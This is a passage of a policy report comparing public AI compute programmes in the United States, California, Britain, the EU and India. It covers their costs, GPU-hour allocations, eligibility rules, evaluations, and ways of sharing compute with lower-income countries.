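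The legislation would give researchers computing time, data sets, training and structured access to AI models, much as Anderljung and colleagues proposed in 2022. According to BillTrack50 (2026), the Senate version also makes a management office responsible for research security and lets the office charge fees, with a free tier. OpenMined notes that the House version allows NAIRR to accept donations from companies and federal agencies. The legislation would therefore continue the pooling model and give it a firmer legal basis.

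The bill itself would not pay for any chips, because Congress normally authorises a programme in one law and funds it in another, which it has to renew each year. *Now More Than Ever, Foundational AI Research and Infrastructure* (2025) noted in June 2025 that Congress had neither fully authorised nor fully funded NAIRR. The following month, a Senate committee proposed $30 million for the pilot in the 2026 fiscal year, according to the Council of Graduate Schools' *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary* (2025). A legal duty to run NAIRR would make funding requests harder to refuse, but Congress could still give it too little to meet demand.

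### CalCompute

California has considered building a public cloud computing cluster instead. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, provides for one called CalCompute, though the law mainly requires developers of frontier models to be more open about safety. A state that owned its chips could promise researchers a fixed amount of computing time for several years, and no donor could pause their access. But it would first have to find the money, and then replace the chips as they aged.

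SB 53 calls for a 14-member consortium of academics, technology experts and others to write a plan for the CalCompute cluster by 1 January 2027, but it does not order anyone to build it. The plan must estimate what CalCompute would cost, suggest who might pay, and recommend how to govern it and who should use it. The consortium can't form until the legislature provides funding.

The legislature had provided no money for CalCompute by May 2026, according to the UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project. In July an outside group was asking for donations on the crowdfunding site Manifund so that it could write the report itself. As of August, the State of California's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, an entry in its register of official reports, still showed nothing filed. CalCompute therefore has no machine, and there is no public sign of money to build one.

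New York has got further with Empire AI, a consortium that gives the state's leading universities shared access to high-performance computing. NSF's regional hubs could help other states do something similar, since they combine federal money with contributions from states, companies and charities. But a Californian researcher who needs GPU-hours this year still has three practical options: NAIRR, her university's machines or a commercial cloud.

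## The United Kingdom and the European Union: publicly owned machines

Researchers in Britain and the European Union can apply to programmes that have their own supercomputers. The British government pays for the machines in its AI Research Resource (AIRR), and universities run them. In the EU, a public partnership called EuroHPC buys supercomputers together with the countries that host them. Unlike NAIRR's administrators, those who run these programmes know roughly how many GPU-hours they will have next year, so they can promise a project a fixed number.

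Owning a computer is cheap if people keep it busy. Isambard-AI, Britain's most powerful public machine, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, the same kind as Alps, and was a £225 million investment, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026). If its chips never stopped, they would supply:

5,448 chips × 8,760 hours ≈ 47.7 million GPU-hours a year

Over five years, £225 million is about 94p per GPU-hour, though this may not include electricity and staff. If the chips were idle half the time, each hour used would cost £1.89. The government valued AIRR time at a little over £3 per GPU-hour in June 2026, so a busy public machine looks like good value.

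The owner also has to replace the machine as it ages. Salmon (2026) reports in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* that Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers between November 2025 and November 2026. Dawn, AIRR's other original machine, fell from 92nd to 117th.

Researchers can also have their work interrupted on publicly owned machines. The government and UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, can pause any AIRR project to make room for urgent national work. They promise to give as much notice as possible and to help with rescheduling.

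### The twentyfold expansion

The government confirmed funding for Isambard-AI in late 2023, and the full machine was running by mid-2025, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*. That is very fast for a public building project. Dawn, at the University of Cambridge, is smaller, with 1,024 Intel chips.

In January 2025 the government promised to expand AIRR at least twentyfold by 2030, and it has committed an extra £1 billion. The first stage of AIRR cost £250 million. At the same prices, adding 19 times that capacity would cost £4.75 billion, so computing power would have to become almost five times cheaper for £1 billion to be enough. If the speed of AI chips per dollar keeps doubling every two years, as in the estimates that Pilz and colleagues cite, this would take about four and a half years. The budget would therefore buy the most computing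 power if the government bought most of the chips shortly before the deadline, but that would be too late for researchers who need them in 2027.

Some of the expansion is already under way. DSIT's *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection* (2026) mentions Zenith, a new supercomputer at Cambridge, and invites bids to host another machine. (DSIT was the government's science department, whose work on AIRR has since passed to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.)

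The government will rent some of the new capacity. DSIT's *AIRR Expansion AI Cloud Compute* describes a mix of publicly hosted machines and commercial cloud services. In July 2026 a pilot offered researchers credits to spend with approved cloud companies and gave them one week to apply, according to the government's *Cloud access call* (2026). Renting lets AIRR grow quickly and stop paying when demand falls, but it also makes the programme more like NAIRR, where companies supply part of the compute.

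### Who can apply, and for how much

AIRR offers separate routes for beginners, small firms and larger research projects. The table draws on the government's guide, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, and its *AI open access call* (2026). The figures for the AI for Science call come from *AI Research Resource Compute Opportunity* (2025), a notice from C2D3, a data science centre at Cambridge.

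| Route | Intended users | GPU-hours per project | Time to use them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | First-time users and people testing code | Up to 10,000 | 3 months |
| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized firms | Up to 20,000 | 3 months |
| Innovator (closed January 2026) | Larger research teams and partnerships | 50,000 to 150,000 | 6 months |
| AI for Science (closed December 2025) | Researchers in priority sciences | 200,000 to 1 million | – |
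| AI open access (closed July 2026) | Universities, companies and public bodies | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |

If the doctoral student with the data-filtering project were at a British university, she would have trouble finding a suitable route. Her project needs 30,000 GPU-hours, which is three times the Gateway limit. Rapid Access is only for firms, and the larger calls start at 50,000. Her supervisor could ask for 50,000 and add a third model with a different filter, which might improve the study. But the gap is oddly placed, because the scientific argument is strongest for projects of between a thousand and a hundred thousand GPU-hours.

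The open access call offered up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI, enough for 160 of the smallest awards or five of the largest. It covered subjects such as fusion energy, medical research, materials science and AI for scientific discovery. As with NAIRR, applicants had to show that they had used GPUs before. They also had to explain how they would handle ethical questions. The call provided no money for salaries.

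Each applicant reviewed up to five other applicants' proposals, and anyone who missed the review deadline became ineligible for an award. To remove the incentive to give competitors low marks, UKRI divided applicants into pools so that nobody's scores could affect the ranking of their own proposal. UKRI should be able to find reviewers quickly this way, though some may know little about the proposals they receive.

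UKRI then sorted the proposals into three tiers. The top tier had first claim on the machine time, and the middle tier could receive what was left. If there wasn't enough for everyone in a tier, officials could choose partly at random. This can be fair, because reviewers can usually tell a strong proposal from a weak one but are much less reliable at ranking two good ones, and a lottery doesn't favour better-known applicants.

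To comply with British subsidy law, firms also can't receive compute worth more than a set share of their project's eligible costs. For industrial research the limit is 70 per cent for a small firm and 60 per cent for a medium-sized one. For experimental development, which is closer to a finished product, the limits are 45 and 35 per cent.

Suppose a small firm wins 100,000 GPU-hours, worth £300,000 at £3 each. For industrial research, the whole project must cost at least £429,000, so the firm must find £129,000. For experimental development, it must find £367,000. Requiring the firm to risk its own money gives the public some protection against value capture, but no share of the profits.

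### What the largest award can train

The largest award, 1.4 million GPU-hours, is less than a quarter of the 6 million that Apertus's main run used. The entire call had fewer GPU-hours to award than the 9 million that the Swiss centre allocated to Apertus 1.5.

Still, training Olmo 3 took about 1.38 million GPU-hours, including post-training. A British team that already had a tested recipe could in principle train a similar model with one award of 1.4 million.

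The difficulty would be getting enough chips at once. 1.4 million GPU-hours spread evenly over a year keeps only 160 chips busy, while Olmo 3 needed more than six times as many running together. The open access call sets usage quotas over the life of each project so that everyone gets predictable access. This suits a team running hundreds of small experiments, but a team training one large model would need to agree an exception before it started.

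### Open-source developers and start-ups

In June 2026 the government set aside 160,000 GPU-hours for an Open-Source AI Builder Fund. Its press release, *New backing for open-source AI builders, data centre design challenge* (2026), values the hours at over £500,000. The hours go to the strongest projects from a weekend hackathon that the government ran with Nvidia. One winning team built a tool that finds patients overlooked on hospital waiting lists and drafts letters to them. Another helps Londoners find the nearest library or public toilet.

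The fund is very small, equal to about 29 hours of Isambard-AI's full capacity. That may be enough, because tools like these can use an existing model. The winners also get advice from the government's AI engineers, which could easily be worth more to them than the computing time.

Start-ups have asked for far more. They apply through Sovereign AI, a government-backed venture fund that also gives companies computing time. The fund announced in *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026) that it had received over 200 applications in three months, for more than 67 million GPU-hours. Isambard-AI would need almost 17 months to supply that much, with no time left for scientists. At £3 per GPU-hour, the requests were worth about £200 million, nearly as much as the machine cost.

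The average request was for about 335,000 GPU-hours. Start-ups have a strong incentive to ask for more than they need when the hours are free, so the total requested overstates the shortage. The fund responded by doubling the compute available to the start-ups it supports, but did not publish the amount.

Sovereign AI describes compute as a "non-equity" form of support, meaning that the government doesn't receive shares in exchange. But the fund also invests in companies, so the public could profit if one of them does well. Finland had no such stake in Silo AI through LUMI when AMD bought the company. The weakness is that a fund that owns part of a company has a financial reason to give it more machine time.

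### What the first evaluation found

In November 2026 the government published a baseline evaluation of AIRR by the consultancy London Economics. London Economics examined whether AIRR had improved access to compute and whether this had led to more science, a more skilled workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI. The contract was worth £265,224, according to DSIT's *Monitoring and Evaluation of the AI Research Resource* (2025).

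London Economics judged the first stage a success and called the speed of the set-up "remarkable". Universities were the heaviest users, with 414 projects at 43 institutions. The vast majority of surveyed users thought the benefits of AIRR had outweighed the time and resources needed to get access. About two-fifths said access had led to innovations, new products or new services.

By the summer of 2026, the number of projects Isambard-AI had supported had grown to around 1,000, with more than 4,000 users in universities and elsewhere. The University of Bristol's account also quotes the centre's director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, who thinks demand had been "pent up".

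The number of projects is good evidence that researchers wanted the machines. The survey is much weaker evidence of what the machines achieved, because it covered only people who had received computing time. They know whether they made something new, but they can only guess whether they would have made it anyway. Some might have rented chips, used their university's cluster, or done a smaller version of the same project. They also have a reason to sound enthusiastic, since many will want more hours next year. The survey left out people whose applications failed and those who never applied because they had no experience with GPUs.

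The timing was also difficult, because AIRR launched in July 2025 and the evaluation contract was due to end about eight months later, in March 2026. A team can release software in that time, but it is very little time to develop a drug or publish a major scientific result. The category "innovations, products or services" is also broad and could include anything from a new cancer test to slightly faster code.

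The government's *Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* advises evaluators to think early about a clear baseline and to design experiments that can detect different effects on different groups. For AIRR, that would mean testing whether 10,000 GPU-hours benefit a small university department more than a large one.

The 2026 open access call chose projects partly at random, which offers a better way to measure the effect of an award. If two proposals were in the same tier and a lottery gave time to only one, the difference between the teams a year later is unlikely to be due to the quality of their ideas. Suppose 40 projects win such a lottery and 40 lose. If 16 of the winners and 12 of the losers later release a useful model or data set, the award seems to have raised the success rate from 30 to 40 per cent, an increase that a survey of winners alone could not detect.

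With so few projects, a difference that small could easily be chance, so evaluators would need to combine results from several calls. They would also need to follow the unsuccessful applicants, which costs little compared with the machines. If most of them rented chips elsewhere, the government would learn that it had mainly saved the successful applicants money.

### Signs of strain, and a doubtful forecast

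London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity during the period it studied, but that demand was already beginning to approach the system's limits, mainly because of new commitments such as the start-up route. The favourable survey results therefore come from a period when users probably faced less competition for the machines than they do now.

Another consultancy, Technopolis, forecast future demand in a separate report for the government. According to Salmon, Technopolis estimated demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year now and 1.1 trillion by 2031. That would be about a 30-fold increase, compared with 20-fold for AIRR.

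These estimates are hard to believe. Using 33 billion H100-hours in a year would take almost 3.8 million H100s running continuously, more than a fifth of Stanford HAI's estimate of the world total. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* puts Britain's share of the world's computing power at about 3 per cent. British users can rent chips abroad, but hardly on that scale.

Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet around 15 per cent of current demand. That would be about 5 billion of the 33 billion GPU-hours, roughly a hundred times what Isambard-AI can supply. The percentage may instead reflect where survey respondents do their computing, and Technopolis warns that the survey probably over-represents users of national machines. It is easier to accept its more modest findings that national facilities provide a little under a third of academic usage and that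 references to AI are growing across many subjects, most quickly in the arts and humanities.

The government's *Compute evidence annex* suggests that the public sector alone could need 0.2 gigawatts of computing by 2030, 20 times the combined capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn. Much of the growth would come from healthcare. If hospitals and government departments used AIRR to meet this demand, even a twentyfold expansion could leave researchers no better off.

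### The estimate of £6 for every £1

A companion report estimates that Britain's public investment in AI compute returns £6 for every £1 spent. This is a central estimate for the country's AI compute investments in general, so it can't show whether AIRR itself returned six times its cost or whether the next award will.

Any such estimate depends on what would have happened without the public money. Suppose AIRR gives a medical start-up 100,000 GPU-hours, worth £300,000, and the company uses them to make a product that brings £1.8 million in benefits. The return is £6 for every £1 if the company could not otherwise have made the product. If it would have rented the same chips from a cloud company, patients would have had the product anyway, and the award only saved the company £300,000. If the award made the product available a year sooner, the benefit is that extra year of use.

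It also matters who receives the benefit. The Treasury would not receive all of a £6 return to the economy, and much of it could go to a company's shareholders. That may still be a sensible use of public money, but it is not the same as improving science or spreading economic power. A high average return also would not prove that 20 times as much compute would earn the same rate of return, since a good programme starts with its most promising projects.

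The government recently cut its estimate of what AI could add to the economy by 2030, from £400 billion to £120 billion (Stan, 2026, *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*). The AI minister acknowledged that the larger number came from a report Google had commissioned. The £6 estimate is a separate calculation and may be sounder, but the government is asking for £1 billion more and should be able to show how that estimate changes under less favourable assumptions.

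### Europe's AI Factories

EuroHPC's members include the EU and more than 30 European countries. It pays up to half the cost of its largest machines and gets a matching share of the computing time, so a Finnish researcher may be able to apply to EuroHPC or to her own country for time on the same computer.

The EU is now turning these supercomputing centres into what it calls AI Factories, with new chips and staff who help users with data and software. According to *Built for Purpose?*, a study by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, the plan would add computing power equivalent to as many as 25,000 H100 chips for start-ups, smaller firms, researchers and public bodies. By October 2025 EuroHPC had selected 19 AI Factories.

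EuroHPC opened three routes for companies in 2025, aimed mainly at start-ups and smaller firms:

| Route | Intended users | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Playground | Firms new to supercomputers | Up to 5,000 |
| Fast Lane | Firms that already know how to use them | Up to 50,000 |
| Large Scale | Firms with bigger training projects | More than 50,000 |

Applicants must be based in the EU or in a country that takes part in the relevant EU programmes. Computing time is free for research and innovation, but companies pay for ordinary commercial use. Scientists apply separately, through calls for AI in science and for projects with EU research funding.

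Unlike the British routes, the European ones cover mid-sized requests. A small firm that needs 30,000 GPU-hours can use the Fast Lane, but in Britain its request would be above the Rapid Access limit and below the minimum for the open access call.

Several countries can also jointly buy a machine that none of them would buy alone. LUMI-AI, the successor to LUMI, will be in Kajaani in northern Finland, and EuroHPC is sharing the cost with Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland. An Estonian university can thus get time on a much larger computer than Estonia could reasonably build, though the Estonian government has to agree with the others on what to buy and when.

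LUMI-AI's AMD chips should suit teams like the one behind Poro, but researchers who wrote their code for Nvidia's chips will have more work to do. Britain's machines are more varied. Isambard-AI uses Nvidia chips, Dawn uses Intel's, and AMD joined AIRR's list of partners in August 2026, according to the government's *AI Research Resource* (2025) page. This variety makes a programme less dependent on one supplier, but a team that moves between machines may have to adapt its code each time.

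### The gigafactories

The EU also wants a few much larger sites, called AI gigafactories, to train and run very large models. Each would have at least 100,000 H100-equivalents, or more than 18 times as many chips as Isambard-AI. If Britain keeps its promise to expand AIRR twentyfold, all of AIRR will be about as large as one gigafactory.

The European Commission announced its gigafactory plan in February 2025, with a €20 billion fund for up to five sites. By June, groups of companies and public bodies had submitted 76 expressions of interest for 60 possible sites in 16 countries. The Commission expects private investors to provide most of the money and help run the sites. In January 2026 EU governments changed EuroHPC's legal basis so that it could support gigafactories. EuroHPC needed this change before it could choose who would build them.

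Private partners make such large sites affordable, but they need a return on their investment. A gigafactory would supply 876 million GPU-hours a year, worth about $1.75 billion at $2 each, and its owners would have to find customers for most of that. Governments would face pressure to cover the losses if the owners found too few customers, and those they did find might be companies that would otherwise have rented from Amazon or Microsoft. The Berlin think tank interface therefore wants each proposal to include expected workloads and commitments from users, and wants the sites to offer something that commercial clouds don't.

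Even a gigafactory might not put Europe at the frontier. If each chip worked at the speed implied by the Apertus team's 90-day estimate, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take about nine months on a gigafactory's 100,000 chips, compared with almost 14 years on Isambard-AI. But today's largest runs are probably bigger, and one 300 times the size of Apertus's would occupy the whole site for three years.

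### Many small awards or a few large ones

Dividing one year of Isambard-AI's capacity among projects of a single size shows how much is at stake in the choice.

| Size of project | GPU-hours each | Projects per year |
|---|---|---|
| Largest Gateway award | 10,000 | 4,770 |
| The student's data-filtering study | 30,000 | 1,590 |
| Data-mixing study by Baniecki and colleagues | 51,000 | 936 |
| Largest open access award | 1.4 million | 34 |
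| Apertus, including delays | 8.8 million | 5 |

These are upper limits, because chips fail and need maintenance. A programme can award time in many different amounts, so the choice is less stark in practice. But each Apertus-sized run would take computing time that could have gone to about 290 projects like the student's.

Britain has mostly chosen the smaller projects. Its open access call would not allow a training run like Apertus's, which would need more than six of the largest awards. This choice suits a country that, according to the Tony Blair Institute, lacks the money, land and energy to compete in training frontier models. The institute argues that Britain should concentrate on using AI throughout society instead. But some of Sovereign AI's applicants say they are building frontier models, and a few large allocations to start-ups could use up the computing hours that researchers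 expected.

The European plan puts smaller studies, which have many users, on AI Factories and the few large training runs on gigafactories, so a large run doesn't delay hundreds of smaller studies. This separation does not settle how to divide the money between them. If the gigafactories attract too few paying customers, Europe will have spent public funds on idle chips that the AI Factories' users could have used.

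A programme with only one or two machines should usually put smaller projects first. They answer more questions, and a failed one wastes little computing time. They also give more people the experience that later applications require. Large runs are easier to justify when they would produce something that existing models can't provide, such as good translation into a neglected language, or when a country's engineers need the practice. The programme could invite teams to compete for one such run every year or two. It should announce the dates well in advance so that smaller projects can finish before the machine closes to everyone else.

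## India and countries without large computers

Britain and the EU can choose how to share out their large computers, but most countries host little or no compute for training large models. Foreign companies decide how well the models serve those countries' languages and needs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) warns that this could entrench inequality between countries, and appeals to the internationally recognised right to share in the benefits of scientific progress.

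Language is the most practical part of the argument. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model with little training in a language may answer fluently in it, but with assumptions that come from another language. A farmer who asks about a crop disease or a land dispute could get a confident answer that doesn't fit local conditions, and may have no way to check it.

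### Where the computers are

American companies own most of the world's AI compute, but owners often keep chips in other countries. Figures on where chips are located are less precise than figures on who owns them. *Modi's high-stakes push for sovereign AI faces reality check* (2026), a Bloomberg report in ThePrint, puts India at fewer than 80,000 high-end GPUs and the United States at roughly a hundred times as many. Even if every Indian chip were as powerful as an H100, India would have less than half a per cent of the world's AI compute, though it has more than a sixth of the world's people.

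Africa has far less. At a session recorded in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026), the Kenyan technologist Shikoh Gitau estimated that the continent needs 2.5 million GPU-hours a year and has access to about 5 per cent of that. Five per cent is 125,000 GPU-hours, or about 14 GPUs running nonstop for a year.

Africa's stated need is 2.5 million GPU-hours a year, which Isambard-AI could supply in 19 days. The estimate seems low for a whole continent, since one Swiss project received 9 million GPU-hours, so it may cover only what people are ready to use now. But it suggests that a first step towards fairness would be cheap, at $5 million a year if a GPU-hour costs $2.

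### India's subsidised market

Under the IndiaAI Mission, the Indian government's main AI programme, approved users rent chips by the hour from private companies, and the government pays part of the bill instead of buying the computers itself. The cabinet approved the mission in March 2024 with about $1.1 billion over five years. More than 40 per cent of the money goes to compute, according to *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (Sahdev, 2026).

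Suppliers bid to provide each type of chip, and the lowest bid sets its price. A government reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the upper house of Parliament, describes the first round, in which nineteen companies submitted proposals and ten qualified. Those ten had 18,693 GPUs in total, against a target of 10,000. Most of the chips were already installed, so India could start much faster than a country that had to build a data centre. The bids averaged 42 per cent below market prices.

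According to a second reply in the Rajya Sabha (2025), the state would pay up to 40 per cent of an eligible user's costs. The table shows how the price falls, with rupees converted at about 95 to the dollar. The H100 price comes from *IndiaAI Mission* in The Morung Express.

| Price per GPU-hour | Rupees | Dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Average market price, implied by the discount | about 200 | 2.10 |
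| Average lowest bid | 115 | 1.21 |
| Average price to users | about 65 | 0.68 |
| H100 price to users, July 2025 | 92 | 0.97 |

By March 2026 the pool had 38,231 GPUs, according to IANS (2026). That is seven times as many chips as Isambard-AI has, though many are slower and they are spread among more than a dozen companies. India announced a target of 100,000 by the end of 2026, which it now looks unlikely to meet. Sahdev still counted just over 38,000 in August, and the latest bidding round is for only 10,000 more.

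*Democratising Compute in India* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, a think tank in Bangalore, sets out the main eligibility rules. Researchers need an h-index of at least five (five papers with at least five citations each) or equivalent citations. Start-ups need official recognition and experience with AI. To be recognised, a firm can be no more than ten years old and must never have had annual turnover above 1 billion rupees (about $10.5 million), according to IndiaAI's compute portal. Small and medium-sized firms, students and government bodies can also apply. Requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours a month are approved automatically, and a committee reviews larger ones.

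The student with the data-filtering project would therefore apply to the committee. If it approved her 30,000 GPU-hours at the H100 price, her university would still have to pay 2.76 million rupees, about $29,000. The American and British programmes would charge her nothing. Charging users discourages them from asking for hours they don't need, but it also shuts out departments with no research budget.

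Companies that train foundation models get much better terms. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the state covers all their compute costs for that work and may get a share in the company in return. It was due to take 1 to 2 per cent of Sarvam AI, a Bangalore start-up, according to the Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At the $1.5 billion valuation Sarvam was seeking, that stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million.

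Academics had only 27 of the 190 projects approved by March 2026, while government bodies had 78 and start-ups and smaller firms had 76.

### Idle chips and waiting companies

In February 2026 the Takshashila Institution found just over 300 users on the portal and 15,114 GPUs in use, well under half the pool. It suspects bureaucracy is keeping use low. In October a senior official conceded that there was "not enough uptake", according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The government now plans to encourage the suppliers to sell computing time to customers worldwide at commercial rates.

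Two weeks later, Business Standard's *Artificial intelligence's next big bottleneck in India is a very small chip* (2026) described start-ups waiting three to four months for GPUs. Both reports can be right. A robotics company that needs a particular chip in its own workshop can't use one in a distant data centre, and some established companies are too large or too old for the start-up route. Others may find the paperwork too slow. BharatGen, a publicly backed project which aims to train a model with a trillion parameters, was still waiting for government-funded GPUs when Bloomberg reported on it.

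The official totals make it hard to tell how much computing time the mission has paid for. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports 9.3 million GPU-hours for 237 projects, which the whole pool could supply in ten days. But IndiaAI's *Number of Our Users* lists subsidies of 13.26 billion rupees, enough to buy 115 million GPU-hours at the full average bid. The 9.3 million figure probably leaves out the largest awards, which went to companies training foundation models.

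Until now, suppliers have borne the cost of idle chips. In the latest round, the government will buy five years of GPU time in advance and hand it out as people apply. Ten thousand chips running for five years would supply 438 million GPU-hours. At the earlier average bid, that would cost about 50 billion rupees, nearly half the mission's original budget. India would then run much the same risk of paying for idle chips as a country that owns its machines, but it would not own the chips when the five years ended.

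### What the mission has trained

The Indian government had chosen 20 model proposals for support by July 2026, 12 for large models and eight for small ones. The supported models include Sarvam's language models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, a speech model from Gnani.AI, a video generator from Avataar AI and BharatGen's multilingual models.

The evidence of their quality is weak. The minister's July reply to Parliament, as ANI reported it, gave the number of models, projects and prototypes but no test scores. Bloomberg judged the gap with the most advanced systems to be wide. Sarvam's first major model, built on a model from the French company Mistral, was downloaded only 23 times in two days, though downloads measure interest more than ability.

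Joshi (2026), in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI*, is more positive. She reports that Sarvam's technology supports all 22 of India's official languages and helps rural patients get medical advice through WhatsApp. This shows that somebody found the technology useful enough to deploy, but not that the advice is good. A blind comparison by native speakers, like the one for Romansh, would be much more informative and would cost very little compared with training.

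### What countries agreed in New Delhi

India took the fairness argument to other governments at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, including the United States and China, as endorsing the summit's declaration, along with the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund. They recognised the importance of making AI resources more affordable and accessible so that all countries can "develop, adopt and deploy AI".

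The declaration's signatories promised no compute. They only "take note" of the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which the declaration describes as voluntary and non-binding. The Charter is a framework for promoting access to basic AI resources, supporting local innovation and making AI systems more resilient. According to Singh and colleagues, 25 countries and international organisations endorsed it. Before the summit, the Oxford initiative wanted signatories to commit to open-weight models and culturally representative data sets. The final text says that open-source applications can help "where appropriate".

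*What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means* (Chandrasekhar and Ávila, 2026) contrasts the declaration's weak wording with recent trade agreements, which oblige countries to let data flow freely and to protect trade secrets. A country that wants cheaper GPU-hours has no comparable agreement to enforce. The weak wording probably helped attract so many signatures, since the American delegation strongly opposed any global governance of AI.

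Most of what has followed is national programmes and commercial deals. Companies announced more than $200 billion of AI investment in India around the summit, but most of the resulting computing capacity will belong to foreign cloud providers. IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes*, the official list of the summit's results, includes the Charter and several sets of principles but no shared computer or fund. The next summit is in Geneva in 2027.

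### Maitri, a proposal to share resources

The working group behind the Charter also proposed a platform called Maitri (Multi-Stakeholder AI for Trusted and Resilient Infrastructure), after the Hindi word for friendship. Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who chaired the group with representatives of Kenya and Egypt, described it as software that any country could adopt and adapt. Researchers would use it to find compute, data sets and open models. Better matching of researchers to compute would put idle chips to use and make access easier to arrange. Joining would be voluntary. Maitri is not on the official list of outcomes.

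India could put the idea into practice fairly cheaply. Its 38,231 GPUs could supply Africa's 2.5 million GPU-hours in less than three days, at a cost of about $3 million at the average bid. The suppliers need customers, and the government already wants them to sell abroad. However, many African universities could not pay commercial rates, so someone would have to subsidize them.

Shaun Seow, who runs a network of Asian charities, objected at the same session that distance makes sharing impractical. Signals between India and Indonesia take 50 to 100 milliseconds. That delay matters for a voice assistant but hardly for training, because the chips that exchange results are all in one building and the researcher only sends instructions. Laws that keep data inside a country are a more serious obstacle. They might bar a Kenyan hospital from sending patient records to Hyderabad, although a team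 working with published text could send its data there.

Martin Tisné, who founded the public-interest group Current AI, warned of "white elephant" data centres that countries build and then barely use. India's experience supports his warning. Gitau therefore also scores countries on whether they have the electricity, skilled people and institutions to use compute well. Nigeria ranks highest in Africa for demand, but its power supply holds it back. Such a country may do better to rent computing time abroad than to build a data centre.

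### Adapting a model for Yoruba speakers

Some critics think small countries should not train models from scratch, because adapting an open one costs much less. Suppose a university in Lagos wants a model that can advise farmers in Yoruba, a Nigerian language with tens of millions of speakers. It could take an open model with 8 billion parameters and train it further on 2 billion tokens of Yoruba text, or it could train a model of the same size from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, as the Swiss team did.

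| | Tokens | FLOP by the rule | GPU-hours on H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapting an open model | 2 billion | 9.6 × 10¹⁹ | about 70 |
| Training from scratch | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | about 500,000 |

Failed attempts, and extra text to keep the model from forgetting what it knew, might raise the first figure to one or two thousand. That would still be within India's limit for automatic approval.

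A model trained from scratch would still have to learn mostly from other languages, because nobody has trillions of tokens of Yoruba. Apertus, which covers more than 1,800 languages, also learned mostly from text in languages other than Yoruba. Training from scratch would let the university control that text and give its engineers experience with a large training run, but the model wouldn't necessarily be better at Yoruba.

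Two billion tokens of good Yoruba would be harder to find than the GPU-hours to train on them. Singh and colleagues cite research in Africa in which native speakers found digitised language, taken largely from laws and government documents, very unlike the language they use every day. A farmer may also prefer speaking to typing, and Yoruba uses tone to distinguish words. Singh and colleagues recommend local language centres where speakers, teachers and experts record everyday speech, with long-term pay for the people who label and check the recordings. Masakhane, an African network of researchers and native speakers, already builds data sets this way.

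Sahdev makes a similar case for India, arguing that computing gets cheaper without government help but that nobody but the government will collect data on the country's languages. He is right about the long-run trend, but a researcher who needs chips this year can't wait for it, and a data set is little use to a university that can't afford to train on it. For most language communities, a sensible budget would pay for a lot of recording and a modest amount of compute.

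Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan write in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* that even Sarvam now plans to offer customers other developers' open-weight models, including Chinese ones. The plan has annoyed people who expected a subsidised company to promote Indian models, but it suggests that customers want whichever model works best.

Anyone who adapts existing models depends on someone else to publish the next good one, so a large country like India still has reason to keep a team that can train its own. Smaller countries could share the cost, as Estonia does with LUMI-AI.

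### Dependence on foreign suppliers

Sharing compute can also leave a country more dependent on foreign companies. Joshi points out that American firms supplied all of the IndiaAI Mission's 38,000 GPUs. The American government can restrict chip exports, and India's own 7-nanometre processor, which engineers in Chennai are developing, is not due before 2028.

How much this matters depends on what the supplier controls. A data centre that has already bought its chips can keep using them if the supplier refuses to sell more, though it may lose technical support. A cloud customer can lose access to its computing and data within a day. In 2025 Microsoft blocked Nayara Energy, a Russian-backed Indian oil refiner, from accessing its own data because of sanctions. India's subsidised computing market is somewhere in between, with American chips but mostly Indian operators.

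Joshi thinks complete independence is unrealistic for most countries and recommends "managed interdependence", which means spreading the risk among several partners. Her example is a supercomputer that G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, will build in India with Emirati money. The chips will come from the American firm Cerebras, so India gets an alternative to Nvidia but still depends on American technology. The planned 8 exaflops would equal about 8,000 Nvidia H100 chips if both are measured the same way. Indian law will govern the machine, and the data will stay in India.

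The university in Lagos would be less exposed than a national government. It could rent chips in India for a few weeks, download the finished weights and keep copies of its recordings in Nigeria. If India later withdrew access, the university would have to find another place to train, but farmers could keep using the model. Running the model for millions of farmers every day would create a much more lasting dependence, because it would need chips all the time. A small model that runs on local computers would reduce that dependence.

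Another risk of open data, one that worries Chandrasekhar and Ávila, is that poorer countries will pay to build shared resources that the largest AI companies then use for free. If the university published its recordings, Google could use them to improve its own products. Yoruba speakers might gain from that, but a Nigerian start-up could lose its only advantage. Some new licences require anyone who reuses a community's data to contribute money or shared infrastructure in return. Gitau has proposed that companies provide compute in exchange for African data. The university could ask a company for the few thousand GPU-hours it needs for Yoruba before handing over the recordings.

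## Conditions a programme can attach to its compute

A public compute programme can also set terms, because researchers want its compute. Its officials can check who is applying, review the project's purpose, scrutinise larger awards more closely, secure the machine, monitor its use, and examine a model before anyone publishes it. Every check takes some time or freedom from honest users, and a check that suits one project can be pointless for another.

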